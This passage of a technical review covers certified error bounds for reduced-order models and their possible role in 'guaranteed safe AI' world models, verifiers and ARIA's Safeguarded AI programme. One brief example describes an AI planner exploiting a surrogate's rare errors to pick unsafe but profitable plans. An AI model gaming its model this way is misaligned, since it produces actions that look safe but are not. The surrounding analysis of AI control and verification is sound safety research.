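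One approach translates the reduced model's input $\hat u$ into an input for the full system, using the current states of both. The translation rule, or interface function, continually corrects the full system so that it follows the reduced model. To prove that it succeeds, we need a *simulation function* $S$, which depends on both states and satisfies two conditions at every time step:

$$\alpha\,|y-\hat y|^2\le S,\qquad S_{\text{next}}\le\kappa S+\rho\,|\hat u|^2+\psi,\qquad\text{with }0<\kappa<1 .$$

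The first condition means that the outputs $y$ and $\hat y$ must be close whenever $S$ is small. The second means that $S$ shrinks by a fixed factor at each step, apart from small additions caused by the input and disturbances. Suppose $\alpha=1$, $\kappa=0.9$, $S$ starts at zero, and the additions total at most 0.001 per step. Then $S$ never exceeds $0.001/(1-0.9)=0.01$, so the outputs never differ by more than 0.1.

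In *From Noisy Data to Hierarchical Control*, Samari, Sandberg and colleagues (2026) construct the reduced model, the interface and the simulation function for a linear system with unknown equations, using measurements from a single run. The method requires a known limit on the disturbances and a measurement of every state. *Data-Driven Model Order Reduction of Nonlinear Systems with Noisy Data*, by Samari, Sandberg and colleagues (2025), covers nonlinear systems, including an electronic circuit with 20 states. The user must list the nonlinear terms that might appear in the equations, though an extension allows some to be missing. Samari and colleagues acknowledge that balanced truncation may scale better to large systems.

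### Planning with two error radii

Model predictive control uses a model to plan a short time ahead, applies the first part of the plan, measures the system and plans again. A reduced model makes planning fast enough for systems with many states, but a plan that is safe for the reduced model may not be safe for the real system. The simplest remedy is a fixed safety margin large enough for the worst possible plan, but this margin can be so large that no plan satisfies the constraints.

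Köhler, Scholz and Zeilinger (2025), in *Robust reduced-order model predictive control using peak-to-peak analysis of filtered signals*, let the margin depend on the plan. For a stable linear system without disturbances, the error obeys

$$\dot e=Ae+(I-VW^{\mathsf T})(AVx_r+Bu),$$

where $x_r$ is the reduced state, $V$ converts it into a full state and $W^{\mathsf T}$ converts a full state into a reduced one. The last term is the part of the motion that the reduced model cannot represent, and it depends only on the planned state and input. The controller can therefore calculate a bound on the error by adding a single equation to the reduced model,

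$$\dot\delta=-\lambda\delta+\gamma\big(|x_r|^2+|u|^2\big),$$

with constants $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ for which the output error is provably at most $\sqrt{\lambda\gamma\delta}$. A gentle plan needs only a small margin. Fast inputs usually cause larger errors than slow ones, because reduced models often keep the slowest patterns of motion, so Köhler and colleagues also weight the plan by frequency. On a system of masses, springs and dampers with 100 states, their bounds were more than 10,000 times tighter than earlier ones.

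Nonlinear systems are harder because the reduced model's error also changes how the system responds. *Full-Order Safety for Nonlinear Reduced-Order MPC* (Pabon, Köhler and colleagues, October 2026) proposes tracking two kinds of error separately. The states that a reduced model can represent form a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of full states. The error *along* the manifold is the difference between the predicted and measured reduced coordinates. The error *off* the manifold is the distance between the true state and the point on the manifold with the same reduced coordinates. The controller measures only the reduced coordinates, so it can correct the error along the manifold at every update but never observes the error off it.

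If $p$ limits the error along the manifold and $q$ limits the error off it, the controller computes both from

$$\dot p=\mu_1p+\gamma_1q+b_1,\qquad \dot q=\gamma_2p+\mu_2q+b_2 .$$

The rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ describe how each error grows or decays on its own, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ describe how much each adds to the other, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ account for disturbances and the reduced model's residual. All six can change along the plan. If they are constant, with $\mu_1=-1$, $\mu_2=-2$, $\gamma_1=0.5$, $\gamma_2=0.4$, $b_1=0$ and $b_2=0.01$, then $p$ levels off at 0.0028 and $q$ at 0.0056. If the two coupling rates were both 2, the errors would add to each other faster than they decay, and $p$ and $q$ would grow indefinitely. The controller can still work then if it resets $p$ often enough.

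The planner then tightens each constraint by a weighted sum of $p$ and $q$. Pabon and colleagues prove that if the first plan is feasible and certain conditions hold at the end of the planning horizon, every later plan will be feasible and the full system will always satisfy its constraints.

They tested the controller in three simulations and compared it with one that used the same reduced model without an error margin:

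| System | Full states | Reduced states | Without error margin | With error margin | Basis of the error limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 40 masses | 80 | 2 | Broke the limit in 23 of 48 runs | No violations | Samples, with margins for the gaps between them |
| Burgers equation | 128 | 6 | Broke the limit in all 24 runs | No violations | Proven formulas |
| Soft robot | 9,768 | 2 | Went 13.4 mm into the wall | Stayed 3.7 mm clear | Fitted to data |

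The reduced model of the Burgers equation captured 99.998% of the energy in its snapshots, but the controller built on it still violated the limit in every run, though by less than 1%. A good average fit therefore does not guarantee safety when the plan reaches the edge of a constraint.

The robot is a soft structure pulled by four cables, and its tip has to follow an ellipse that passes partly behind a wall. With the uncorrected controller, the robot was 13.4 mm into the wall when the reduced model showed it 0.1 mm clear. The corrected controller typically took 0.9 milliseconds to find a plan, well within the 20 milliseconds between updates. Simulating the full model over one planning horizon took 560 milliseconds, which was too slow for real-time planning.

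But the robot result is not a safety proof, because the full model was too large for Pabon and colleagues to calculate the error rates. Instead, they fitted the rates to prediction errors from ten earlier runs with the same robot, the same wall and similar ellipses. They later refitted the limits to 202 runs, added a 10% margin, and tested their controller and an older one on new ellipses. In all 14 tests, the robot avoided the wall and both errors stayed within their limits. This is good evidence for similar tasks, but it does not rule out a larger error elsewhere. Of the three examples, only the chain of masses meets every condition of the theorem. For the Burgers equation, Pabon and colleagues left out the condition at the end of the planning horizon. Each feasible plan is still safe until the next update, but another feasible plan is not guaranteed to exist after that.

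The margin also affects performance. On the chain of masses, the reduced controller ran 61 times faster than a controller that planned with the full model, but its objective value, which penalizes deviation from the target and control effort, was 35% higher. An older method that treats the nonlinear forces as an unknown disturbance found no feasible plan in any of the 48 runs.

### Keeping an optimiser where the model is accurate

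Design optimisation has a similar problem, because an optimiser can exploit the surrogate's errors. In *A Certified Trust Region Reduced Basis Approach to PDE-Constrained Optimization*, Qian, Grepl and colleagues (2017) prevent this by restricting the search to a trust region, where the bound on the relative error in the objective function is below a threshold, initially 10%.

When the optimiser proposes a new design, the algorithm compares it with a reference design found by a simple downhill step. Suppose the reference has a predicted cost of 10 and the error bound for the new design is 0.5:

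- If the new design has a predicted cost of 9, its true cost is at most 9.5. The algorithm accepts it.
- If the predicted cost is 9.8, the true cost could be on either side of 10. The algorithm runs the full model and accepts the design only if its cost is no higher than 10.
- If the predicted cost is 10.6, the true cost is at least 10.1. The algorithm rejects the design and shrinks the trust region.

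When the reduced model is no longer accurate enough at an accepted design, the algorithm solves the full model there and adds the solution to the basis, along with an adjoint solution for the gradient. It has no separate offline stage, so it doesn't solve the full model for designs far from the optimiser's path. It stops when the size of the predicted gradient plus its error bound is below a tolerance, which proves that the full model's gradient is also below that tolerance. The result may still be only a local optimum.

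The test case was a cooling fin with up to six unknown parameters, which the optimiser had to infer from a measured temperature. The full model had 17,899 unknowns. The method needed up to 86% fewer full solves than optimising the full model directly.

The method succeeded even though some of its error bounds were extremely loose. For a reduced model with six parameters and 48 basis functions, built in advance for comparison, the bounds were on average 129 times the true error for the objective function and about 490,000 times for the gradient. But the errors were so small that the largest relative bounds in a test set were 0.002% for the objective function and 10% for the gradient. An optimiser can tolerate a 10% error in the gradient because it needs only a roughly correct direction until it gets close to the optimum. Banholzer, Keil and colleagues developed further variants of the method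 in *An Adaptive Projected Newton Non-Conforming Dual Approach for Trust-Region Reduced Basis Approximation* (2020).

### Treating a network's error as a disturbance

A system can be hard to verify even with only two or three states if its equations are strongly nonlinear. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, replace such equations with a neural network that is easier to analyse. If the system is $\dot x=f(x)$, they train a network $N$ and prove that

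$$\|f(x)-N(x)\|\le\varepsilon$$

for every state $x$ in the region of interest. They then verify the system $\dot x=N(x)+d$, where the disturbance $d$ can take any value of size at most $\varepsilon$ at any moment. Every trajectory of the original system is also a trajectory of this one, because we can choose $d=f(x)-N(x)$ along it. If no trajectory of the new system is unsafe, the original is safe.

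For example, let $\dot x=-x^2$, with $x$ starting at 1. Between 0 and 1, the straight line $-x+\tfrac18$ differs from $-x^2$ by at most $\tfrac18$. The largest solution that the disturbance allows is therefore

$$x(t)=\tfrac14+\tfrac34e^{-t}.$$

At time 1 this proves that $x$ is below 0.53, and the true value is 0.5. However, it can never prove that $x$ falls below 0.25, although $x$ really decays to zero. Adding one unit to the network gives

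$$N(x)=-\tfrac12x-\max\!\big(0,\,x-\tfrac12\big)+\tfrac1{32},$$

which reduces the error to $\tfrac1{32}$ and the lowest level we can approach to 0.125.

Here $\varepsilon$ limits the residual, and the reachable-set computation replaces the stability estimate used in the residual bounds. This computation tracks how the disturbance can spread through the system, so the method needs no Lipschitz constant. However, the reachable set still grows quickly if the system amplifies small disturbances.

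To prove the error limit $\varepsilon$, Abate and colleagues use an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of formulas. The solver searches for a state where the network's error exceeds $\varepsilon$. If it finds one, they add that state and others nearby to the training data and train the network again. If it proves that none exists, the limit holds. Because the network is made of ReLU units, like the $\max$ term in the example, it divides the states into regions with linear equations in each, so SpaceEx can compute the reachable set.

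They compared this with Flow\*, an established tool for nonlinear systems, on six small models. Flow\* was faster on two of them, taking 1.3 seconds against 215 on a jet engine model and 62 against 219 on a steam governor. On a third, Flow\*'s error limits became too large before the end of the time interval, while the neural method finished in 308 seconds. The neural method took between 19 and 59 seconds on each of the other three, which Flow\* could not handle. Flow\* relies on derivatives, and at least two of these three models have equations whose slopes become infinite at some states, as the slope of $\sqrt x$ does at zero.

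The networks had only 10 to 28 hidden units. Certification took the most time, and a larger network also divides the states into more regions, which slows down SpaceEx. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) examines this conflict between accuracy and speed. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) replaces the SMT solver with a faster check. It approximates the original equations by a linear function in each small region, with a proven error bound, and then uses linear bound propagation to compare the network with that function. This works for considerably larger networks and for systems with up to seven states. But a neural abstraction has as many states as the original system, so it cannot by itself make a model with thousands of states small enough to verify.

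Li, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking*, apply the same cycle of training and checking to a model that does have fewer states. A planner uses this simple model to plan a route, and a neural network steers the detailed system along it. A second network defines a region that the tracking error should never leave. An SMT solver searches for combinations of tracking error, planned input and disturbance that violate the conditions for staying in the region, and any it finds go into the training data. Once the solver finds none, the planner keeps the route far enough from every obstacle to allow for the largest error in the region. The guarantee covers only the range of errors that the solver searched, and holds only to the solver's numerical precision.

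## 2024 to 2026: what certified surrogates would offer world models for AI safety

So far, safety proofs built on reduced models have covered particular machines with known equations, such as a chain of masses or a jet engine. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes seeking such proofs for advanced AI systems in general. Alessandro Abate, one of its co-authors, also worked on neural abstractions. Proofs of this kind need a mathematical model of the AI system's surroundings, and a certified surrogate could be part of that model.

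### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot give enough confidence in a powerful AI system. Testers can miss a dangerous behaviour, and conditions change after deployment, partly because of AI itself. Their alternative, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three components. The *world model* describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* proves that, according to the world model, the AI system meets the specification, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it fails to.

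Suppose an AI system schedules power stations. The world model would describe the grid, the weather-dependent supply and customer demand. The specification might cap the probability of a line overheating at one in a million per year. The verifier would check each proposed schedule, and only schedules that pass would reach the grid, so nobody would have to understand how the AI system found them.

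The world model has to cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, be conservative. It also has to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with probabilities (such as a 30% chance of rain), and Knightian uncertainty, where the model can only list the possibilities and the verifier must check them all. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour the second way. For example, a model for a self-driving car could allow a pedestrian to walk in any direction at any plausible speed instead of predicting one path.

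They rank world models by how much safety each type would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote |
| 3 | Causal models, possibly machine-generated, that human experts have fully audited |
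| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

### Where certified surrogates fit

The scale does not list certified surrogates separately, but its definitions suggest where they belong. A neural network trained to imitate a simulation is at level 1, as is the weather model that Hsiang and colleagues tested. But a certificate bounds the surrogate's error relative to a full-order model. If experts have audited the full-order model's equations, the stability bound and the code that computes the residual, the surrogate and its error bound can together reasonably count as level 3, even if the surrogate is an opaque network.

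Level 4 requires a proven sound abstraction, which Dalrymple and colleagues define by pairing real and abstract states, much as Girard and Pappas did. A reduced model with a proven error bound can meet this definition relative to its full-order model, but level 4 also needs a proof that the full-order model is a sound abstraction of physics. For the thermal block, that would mean deriving the heat equation, with limits on its error, from the behaviour of atoms. Engineers instead measure the conductivities and trust the equation because it has worked before.

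In practice Dalrymple and colleagues are less strict, since they place hand-built engineering models, including those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. They also suggest building physical models in layers, as when scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. Certified error bounds would be useful between these layers, though each layer would add error and could amplify errors from the layers below.

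*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) is the founding document of a programme at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In it, Dalrymple asks for a proof system that can use "abstractions and approximations that have certified error bounds", and asks whether this could apply to solutions of partial differential equations expressed in a basis, as in numerical codes. Finite element models and reduced bases both fit that description.

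### What a certificate would add

The most obvious benefit is speed. A verifier has to cover many possible starting states and disturbances, which can be impractical with a detailed model. In tests by Tran and colleagues, reduced models made several such checks practical. Dalrymple also wants some verifiers to run in real time inside the deployed system, where even a single full-order simulation may take too long.

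The certificate also lets an untrusted AI system build the surrogate. ARIA's programme relies on *certifying algorithms*, which return extra information with each answer so that a much simpler program can check it. A residual bound is similar because it holds however the surrogate produced its answer. But its checker is more complex than one for a logical proof, because it includes floating-point code and a stability constant that someone has to prove for each type of equation.

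Third, certificates would help an AI planner avoid plans that look good only because the model is wrong. Suppose a surrogate predicts a machine's highest temperature perfectly for 9,999 of every 10,000 plans, but predicts 50°C too low for the other one. Its average error is only 0.005°C, yet a planner that examines a million plans will come across about 100 of the bad ones. If running the machine hotter is more profitable, these plans will look unusually attractive, and the planner may well choose one. A valid certificate would give an error bound of at least 50°C for each of them, so the planner could not prove them safe.

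This protection requires a proven bound. If an error indicator fails near a resonance, a planner may find that resonance because the predicted results there are too good. No certificate prevents a planner from exploiting effects that the full-order model omits, such as radiation from a hot surface.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the deployed system for signs that the world model is wrong, and switching to a trusted backup controller when they appear. A certificate makes those signs easier to interpret because it limits how much of a mismatch the surrogate's approximation error can explain. Suppose the surrogate predicts 70°C with a certified error of at most 2°C, and a sensor accurate to within 1°C reads 75°C. The full-order model would predict at most 72°C, while the real temperature is at least 74°C if the sensor is working correctly. The remaining gap must come from an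 error in the full-order model, its inputs or the sensor.

The guarantee in Guaranteed Safe AI is conditional on the world model, and monitoring can detect when that condition fails. One commenter on Ammann (2025), *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, objected that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The objection is fairer as a complaint about the word "guaranteed", which suggests the guarantee is unconditional.

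### The missing reference model

A certified surrogate needs a full-order model that people trust. Engineers have such models for heat conduction in a machine part and the bending of a steel beam. Economists have no comparable equations for a market, and nobody has them for a person deciding whether to believe a chatbot. A program's code defines exactly what it should do, but a residual bound is of little use for software. Changing one bit can change a program's entire behaviour, so a nearly correct state can still lead to a very different result.

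In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the lander's software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the failure risk to software.

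Certificates do not answer this objection, because they do not cover modelling error. Suppose a reduced model of a cooling system is certified to be within 0.5°C of the full-order model, which is within 4°C of the measurements. Making the certificate ten times tighter reduces the total error allowance only from 4.5°C to 4.05°C. The 4°C figure also comes from past measurements, so it may not hold under future conditions.

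Dickson's second objection is that the most serious threats are too complicated to simulate. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex, and predicting the effect of a new virus might require simulating years. Reduced models can cut a simulation's running time from a day to a second, but they help less here because someone must first run the full-order model to obtain snapshots, or at least run its components separately.

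Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some biological proposals would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, replies that a safety model has to be *sound* but need not be precise. A model can correctly put a temperature below 50°C without predicting its exact value. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell through any protein on the cell's surface. That requires modelling a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius instead of a whole body. If no pair of proteins allows entry, the virus cannot infect the cell. Because the test errs on the side of caution, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

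This reply convincingly explains what a proof needs. Certified surrogates also replace an exact answer with a range that must contain it, but the range has to be narrow enough to be useful, and someone has to prove that it contains the truth. For the virus, the proof would need a bound on the error of computed protein interactions, which Ammann does not supply. Another commenter asked how anyone would construct a sound model of human psychology, which would be even harder.

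Ammann accepts much of this limitation. In Ammann's view, the approach suits fields that are well understood scientifically and not dominated by chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It suits chatbots poorly because natural language is too open-ended to specify formally. Problems that depend on what particular individuals do are also difficult, unless their actions average out over a large population.

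Some useful models don't need a certificate. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, where the hardest part to model was the soft rubber on the bat. Adding three springs to the simulation approximated the rubber well enough for the robot to beat most humans. As Ammann notes, this approximation has no certified error bound, though monitoring could detect when the real ball behaves differently from the simulated one. That may be enough for table tennis, where a mistake loses a point, but a medical device would need stronger evidence.

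Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the state of the world accurately enough to start the model. The best brain map of 2024 covered about a millionth of a human brain and took up 1.4 petabytes. Ammann answers that a model with explicit uncertainty does not need exact starting conditions. Reachable-set calculations already start from a region of possible states. But a larger starting region generally produces a larger range of outcomes, so measurement accuracy still matters. It is also difficult to show that the physical machine matches the one in the proof. A certificate for a block with a conductivity of 2 does not apply if a manufacturing defect has reduced the conductivity to 1.

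### A small error at every step

To show how a safety proof could allow for a faulty world model, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. Suppose an AI system satisfies its specification over $n$ steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. The AI system should then satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least

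$$(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

Even a small $\varepsilon$ soon uses up the guarantee:

| Chance that the model is wrong, per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.00001 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

If the model makes an average of one error per thousand steps, the guaranteed probability of safety after 1,000 steps is only 0.37. A controller that acts once a second takes 1,000 steps in about 17 minutes. The real probability of safety may be much higher, because many modelling errors do no harm, but that can't be assumed in the proof.

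The formula also assumes that the chance of an error at each step is at most $\varepsilon$, whatever happened in earlier steps. If $\varepsilon$ only bounds the overall chance of an error at each step, the errors might fall on different steps in different runs, and the guarantee is then $1-n\varepsilon$, which is zero for 1,000 steps and $\varepsilon=0.001$.

A rigorous certificate prevents the surrogate from adding to $\varepsilon$, since the safety margin already includes the surrogate's largest possible error. An uncertified surrogate whose error exceeds the margin once in a thousand steps could double $\varepsilon$ from 0.001 to 0.002, which would lower the guarantee after 1,000 steps from 0.37 to 0.14.

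The rest of $\varepsilon$ depends on how well the full-order model matches the world, and has to be estimated from data. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 independent trials without an error, and showing that it is below 0.00001 takes about 300,000. These trials are informative only if future conditions resemble past ones, the assumption that Dalrymple and colleagues criticise in ordinary testing. The proposal still relies on that assumption, but confines it to the world model, where people can inspect it.

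### Chaos and the length of the proof

Error bounds for chaotic systems grow exponentially over time, so a tighter certificate extends a safety proof only slightly. If errors double every hour, a certificate that is a thousand times tighter keeps the proof valid for only about ten more hours.

Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies to the argument that the world is too complex or chaotic to model. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens when the model is unreliable. This is correct, but for a strongly chaotic system the guarantee can weaken until it rules out almost no outcomes.

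They also point out that the most worrying AI systems would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that a world predictable enough for such plans to work should be predictable enough for a good world model. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a plan can work reliably even when its full effects are unpredictable, as when someone smashes a window without knowing where the pieces will land. An attacker needs only one plan that works, perhaps with corrections along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover every permitted plan and disturbance.

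Finally, they reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reason to prefer an explicit model when one is available, but it does not show that a useful one exists for a given problem.

Shortening the time the proof must cover helps more. Ammann describes a design that pairs a capable but unpredictable controller with a simpler backup. Before each step, the software checks that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. The capable controller therefore needs a proof for only the next couple of steps. Such short horizons suit certified surrogates because errors have little time to grow and each new measurement limits how far the predicted state can be from the real one. The design works only if the backup can always recover. A car can usually brake to a stop, but there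 may be no comparable way to undo the release of a pathogen.

### Error bounds without equations

Some environments have no known equations but produce plenty of data. Reinforcement learning has a counterpart to the residual bound, the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh developed around 1998. It applies to a Markov decision process, a model in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state.

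Let $d$ be the largest amount by which the learned model misjudges the probability of any event at the next step, over all states and actions. If the real and modelled systems are in the same state, we can couple their random outcomes so that they move to the same next state with probability at least $1-d$. They then stay together for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-d)^n$. For any policy (a rule for choosing actions), the real probability of reaching an unsafe state within $n$ steps exceeds the modelled one by at most

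$$1-(1-d)^n\le nd .$$

This is the formula from Dalrymple and colleagues with $d$ in place of $\varepsilon$. If the chance of an accident within 1,000 steps is 1% in the model and $d=0.00001$, the real chance is below 2%.

Researchers usually state the lemma for the *value* of a policy, which is the expected sum of its future rewards. A reward $t$ steps ahead is weighted by $\gamma^t$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's rewards are correct, the value computed from the model is off by at most $\gamma d/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $d=0.001$, this bound is 9.9 on a scale from 0 to 100.

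The argument has the same structure as a residual bound, with the one-step error $d$ as the residual and the number of steps determining how much it can accumulate. A familiar weakness is that the lemma treats every error as permanent, even in a system where disturbances quickly die out. It also fails when a model predicts a continuous quantity almost correctly. If the real temperature will be 20°C and the model predicts 20.001°C, $d$ is 1, its maximum value. Other versions measure the distance between predictions, but they need a limit on how much a small change of state can affect the result, which is again a stability constant.

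The greatest difficulty is measuring $d$, because it is a maximum over all states and actions, and the largest error in a continuous space cannot be determined from a finite sample without further assumptions. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2022), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction of Markov Decision Processes*, instead bound an average. They run a trained policy in its environment, learn a much smaller model with finitely many states, and use the recorded steps to estimate the average difference between the model and the environment, with a bound that holds with high probability. For a quantity between 0 and 1, about 26,500 independent samples are enough to estimate the average to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, no matter how many states the environment has.

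An average error over the states a policy visits is weak evidence about rare states. If the average error in value is 0.01, the error in a state the policy visits once in a thousand steps could be as large as 10. The bound also applies only to the policy that produced the data. If an optimiser uses the model to find a better policy, that policy may visit different states, so bounding its error requires new data.

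### Surrogates for social simulations

Epidemiologists and economists often use agent-based models, which simulate many individuals and their interactions. These simulations can serve as full-order models, although theory and experiment support them much less than they support the heat equation. In *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2024) train surrogates for them that respond correctly to interventions, such as a lockdown.

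In their example, people occupy the cells of a square grid. A healthy person with $k$ infected neighbours becomes infected at the next step with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^k$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and three infected neighbours, the probability is 27%. A lockdown sets $\alpha$ to zero for a period. A surrogate trained only on epidemics without lockdowns might reproduce the number of cases well but respond wrongly when $\alpha$ changes.

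Dyer and colleagues therefore run the simulation under many randomly chosen interventions. The user supplies a map that turns the detailed results into totals, such as the number of people infected. The surrogate is trained together with a second map, which translates each intervention into a change to the surrogate. Ideally, translating an intervention and running the surrogate gives the same totals as intervening in the detailed simulation and adding up the results. In their experiments, conventionally trained surrogates could lead decision-makers to choose worse interventions, while the new surrogates closely followed the simulation.

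They measure the remaining error by a divergence $D$, which is zero when the surrogate and the simulation give the same probabilities for the totals. Earlier work on causal abstraction used the largest error over all interventions. Dyer and colleagues use the average, so that users can give more weight to the interventions they are most likely to choose. When the simulation has finitely many states, they prove that a randomly drawn intervention satisfies

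$$\Pr(D\ge t)\le\frac{C}{t},$$

where $C$ is the average cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the surrogate's probabilities fit the simulated results. If $C=0.01$, the divergence reaches 0.1 for at most 10% of interventions.

The bound is often looser than this example suggests, because $C$ includes the simulation's own randomness. If the result is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, $C$ is at least 0.69 even for a perfect surrogate. The bound for $t=0.1$ is then 6.9, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound also applies to interventions drawn at random, whereas a planner searches for the one with the best predicted result. That intervention could be among the 10% that the surrogate gets wrong. Training on interventions makes such mistakes less likely, but a safety proof would need the maximum error, which Dyer and colleagues replaced with an average.

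### ARIA's programme

ARIA has tried to put guaranteed safe AI into practice through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. Its original plan combined mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. AI systems would help experts write world models, and a "gatekeeper" would allow another AI system to act only within proven limits.

Dalrymple listed criteria for the first applications, and several resemble the conditions for a certified surrogate. Scientists should already understand the system and be able to measure it. It should be "predictable in principle", meaning that sensitivity to initial conditions does not overwhelm the prediction. There should be an existing method of prediction or control for comparison, a strong need for reliability, and potential benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Ideally, the remaining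 difficulty should be the number of interacting parts or, failing that, the inefficiency of the computation. Reduced models directly address the inefficiency, and component-based reduced models address both.

Some of the candidate applications fit these criteria better than others. Flight control and medical devices have well-tested physical models. For supply chains, the model has to come from people who know the business. SAILS, a project within the programme, interviewed more than 80 professionals to build mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains. Such interviews can produce a useful reference model, but they cannot establish how far it is from reality. Weather and climate prediction are also candidates, but long-range weather forecasts clearly conflict with the requirement about starting states.

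ARIA changed the plan before most of these ideas could be tested. It had intended to give £18 million to a single organisation for the machine learning work, as its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* explains, but it cancelled that part and moved the money to tools for modelling and verification. In a new version of the programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, attributes the change to faster AI progress than expected and a lower chance of a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

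According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency has given £22 million to eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove software and hardware secure. It dropped a planned funding call for applications that combine software with physical systems, though earlier projects of that kind continue.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start. HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. The main obstacle was the work people had to do to write proofs, and AI systems can now do much more of it. Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs sooner than with models and specifications. Ammann likewise expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions that humans have to audit.

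The new priority also postpones Dalrymple's question about certified approximations. Proofs about software rarely involve solving differential equations, so the eight projects are unlikely to need reduced models of physical systems. Ammann still lists energy, transport, industrial processes and medical devices as later targets. The programme ends in 2027, and in May 2026 ARIA had not decided whether to open another call for applications before then.
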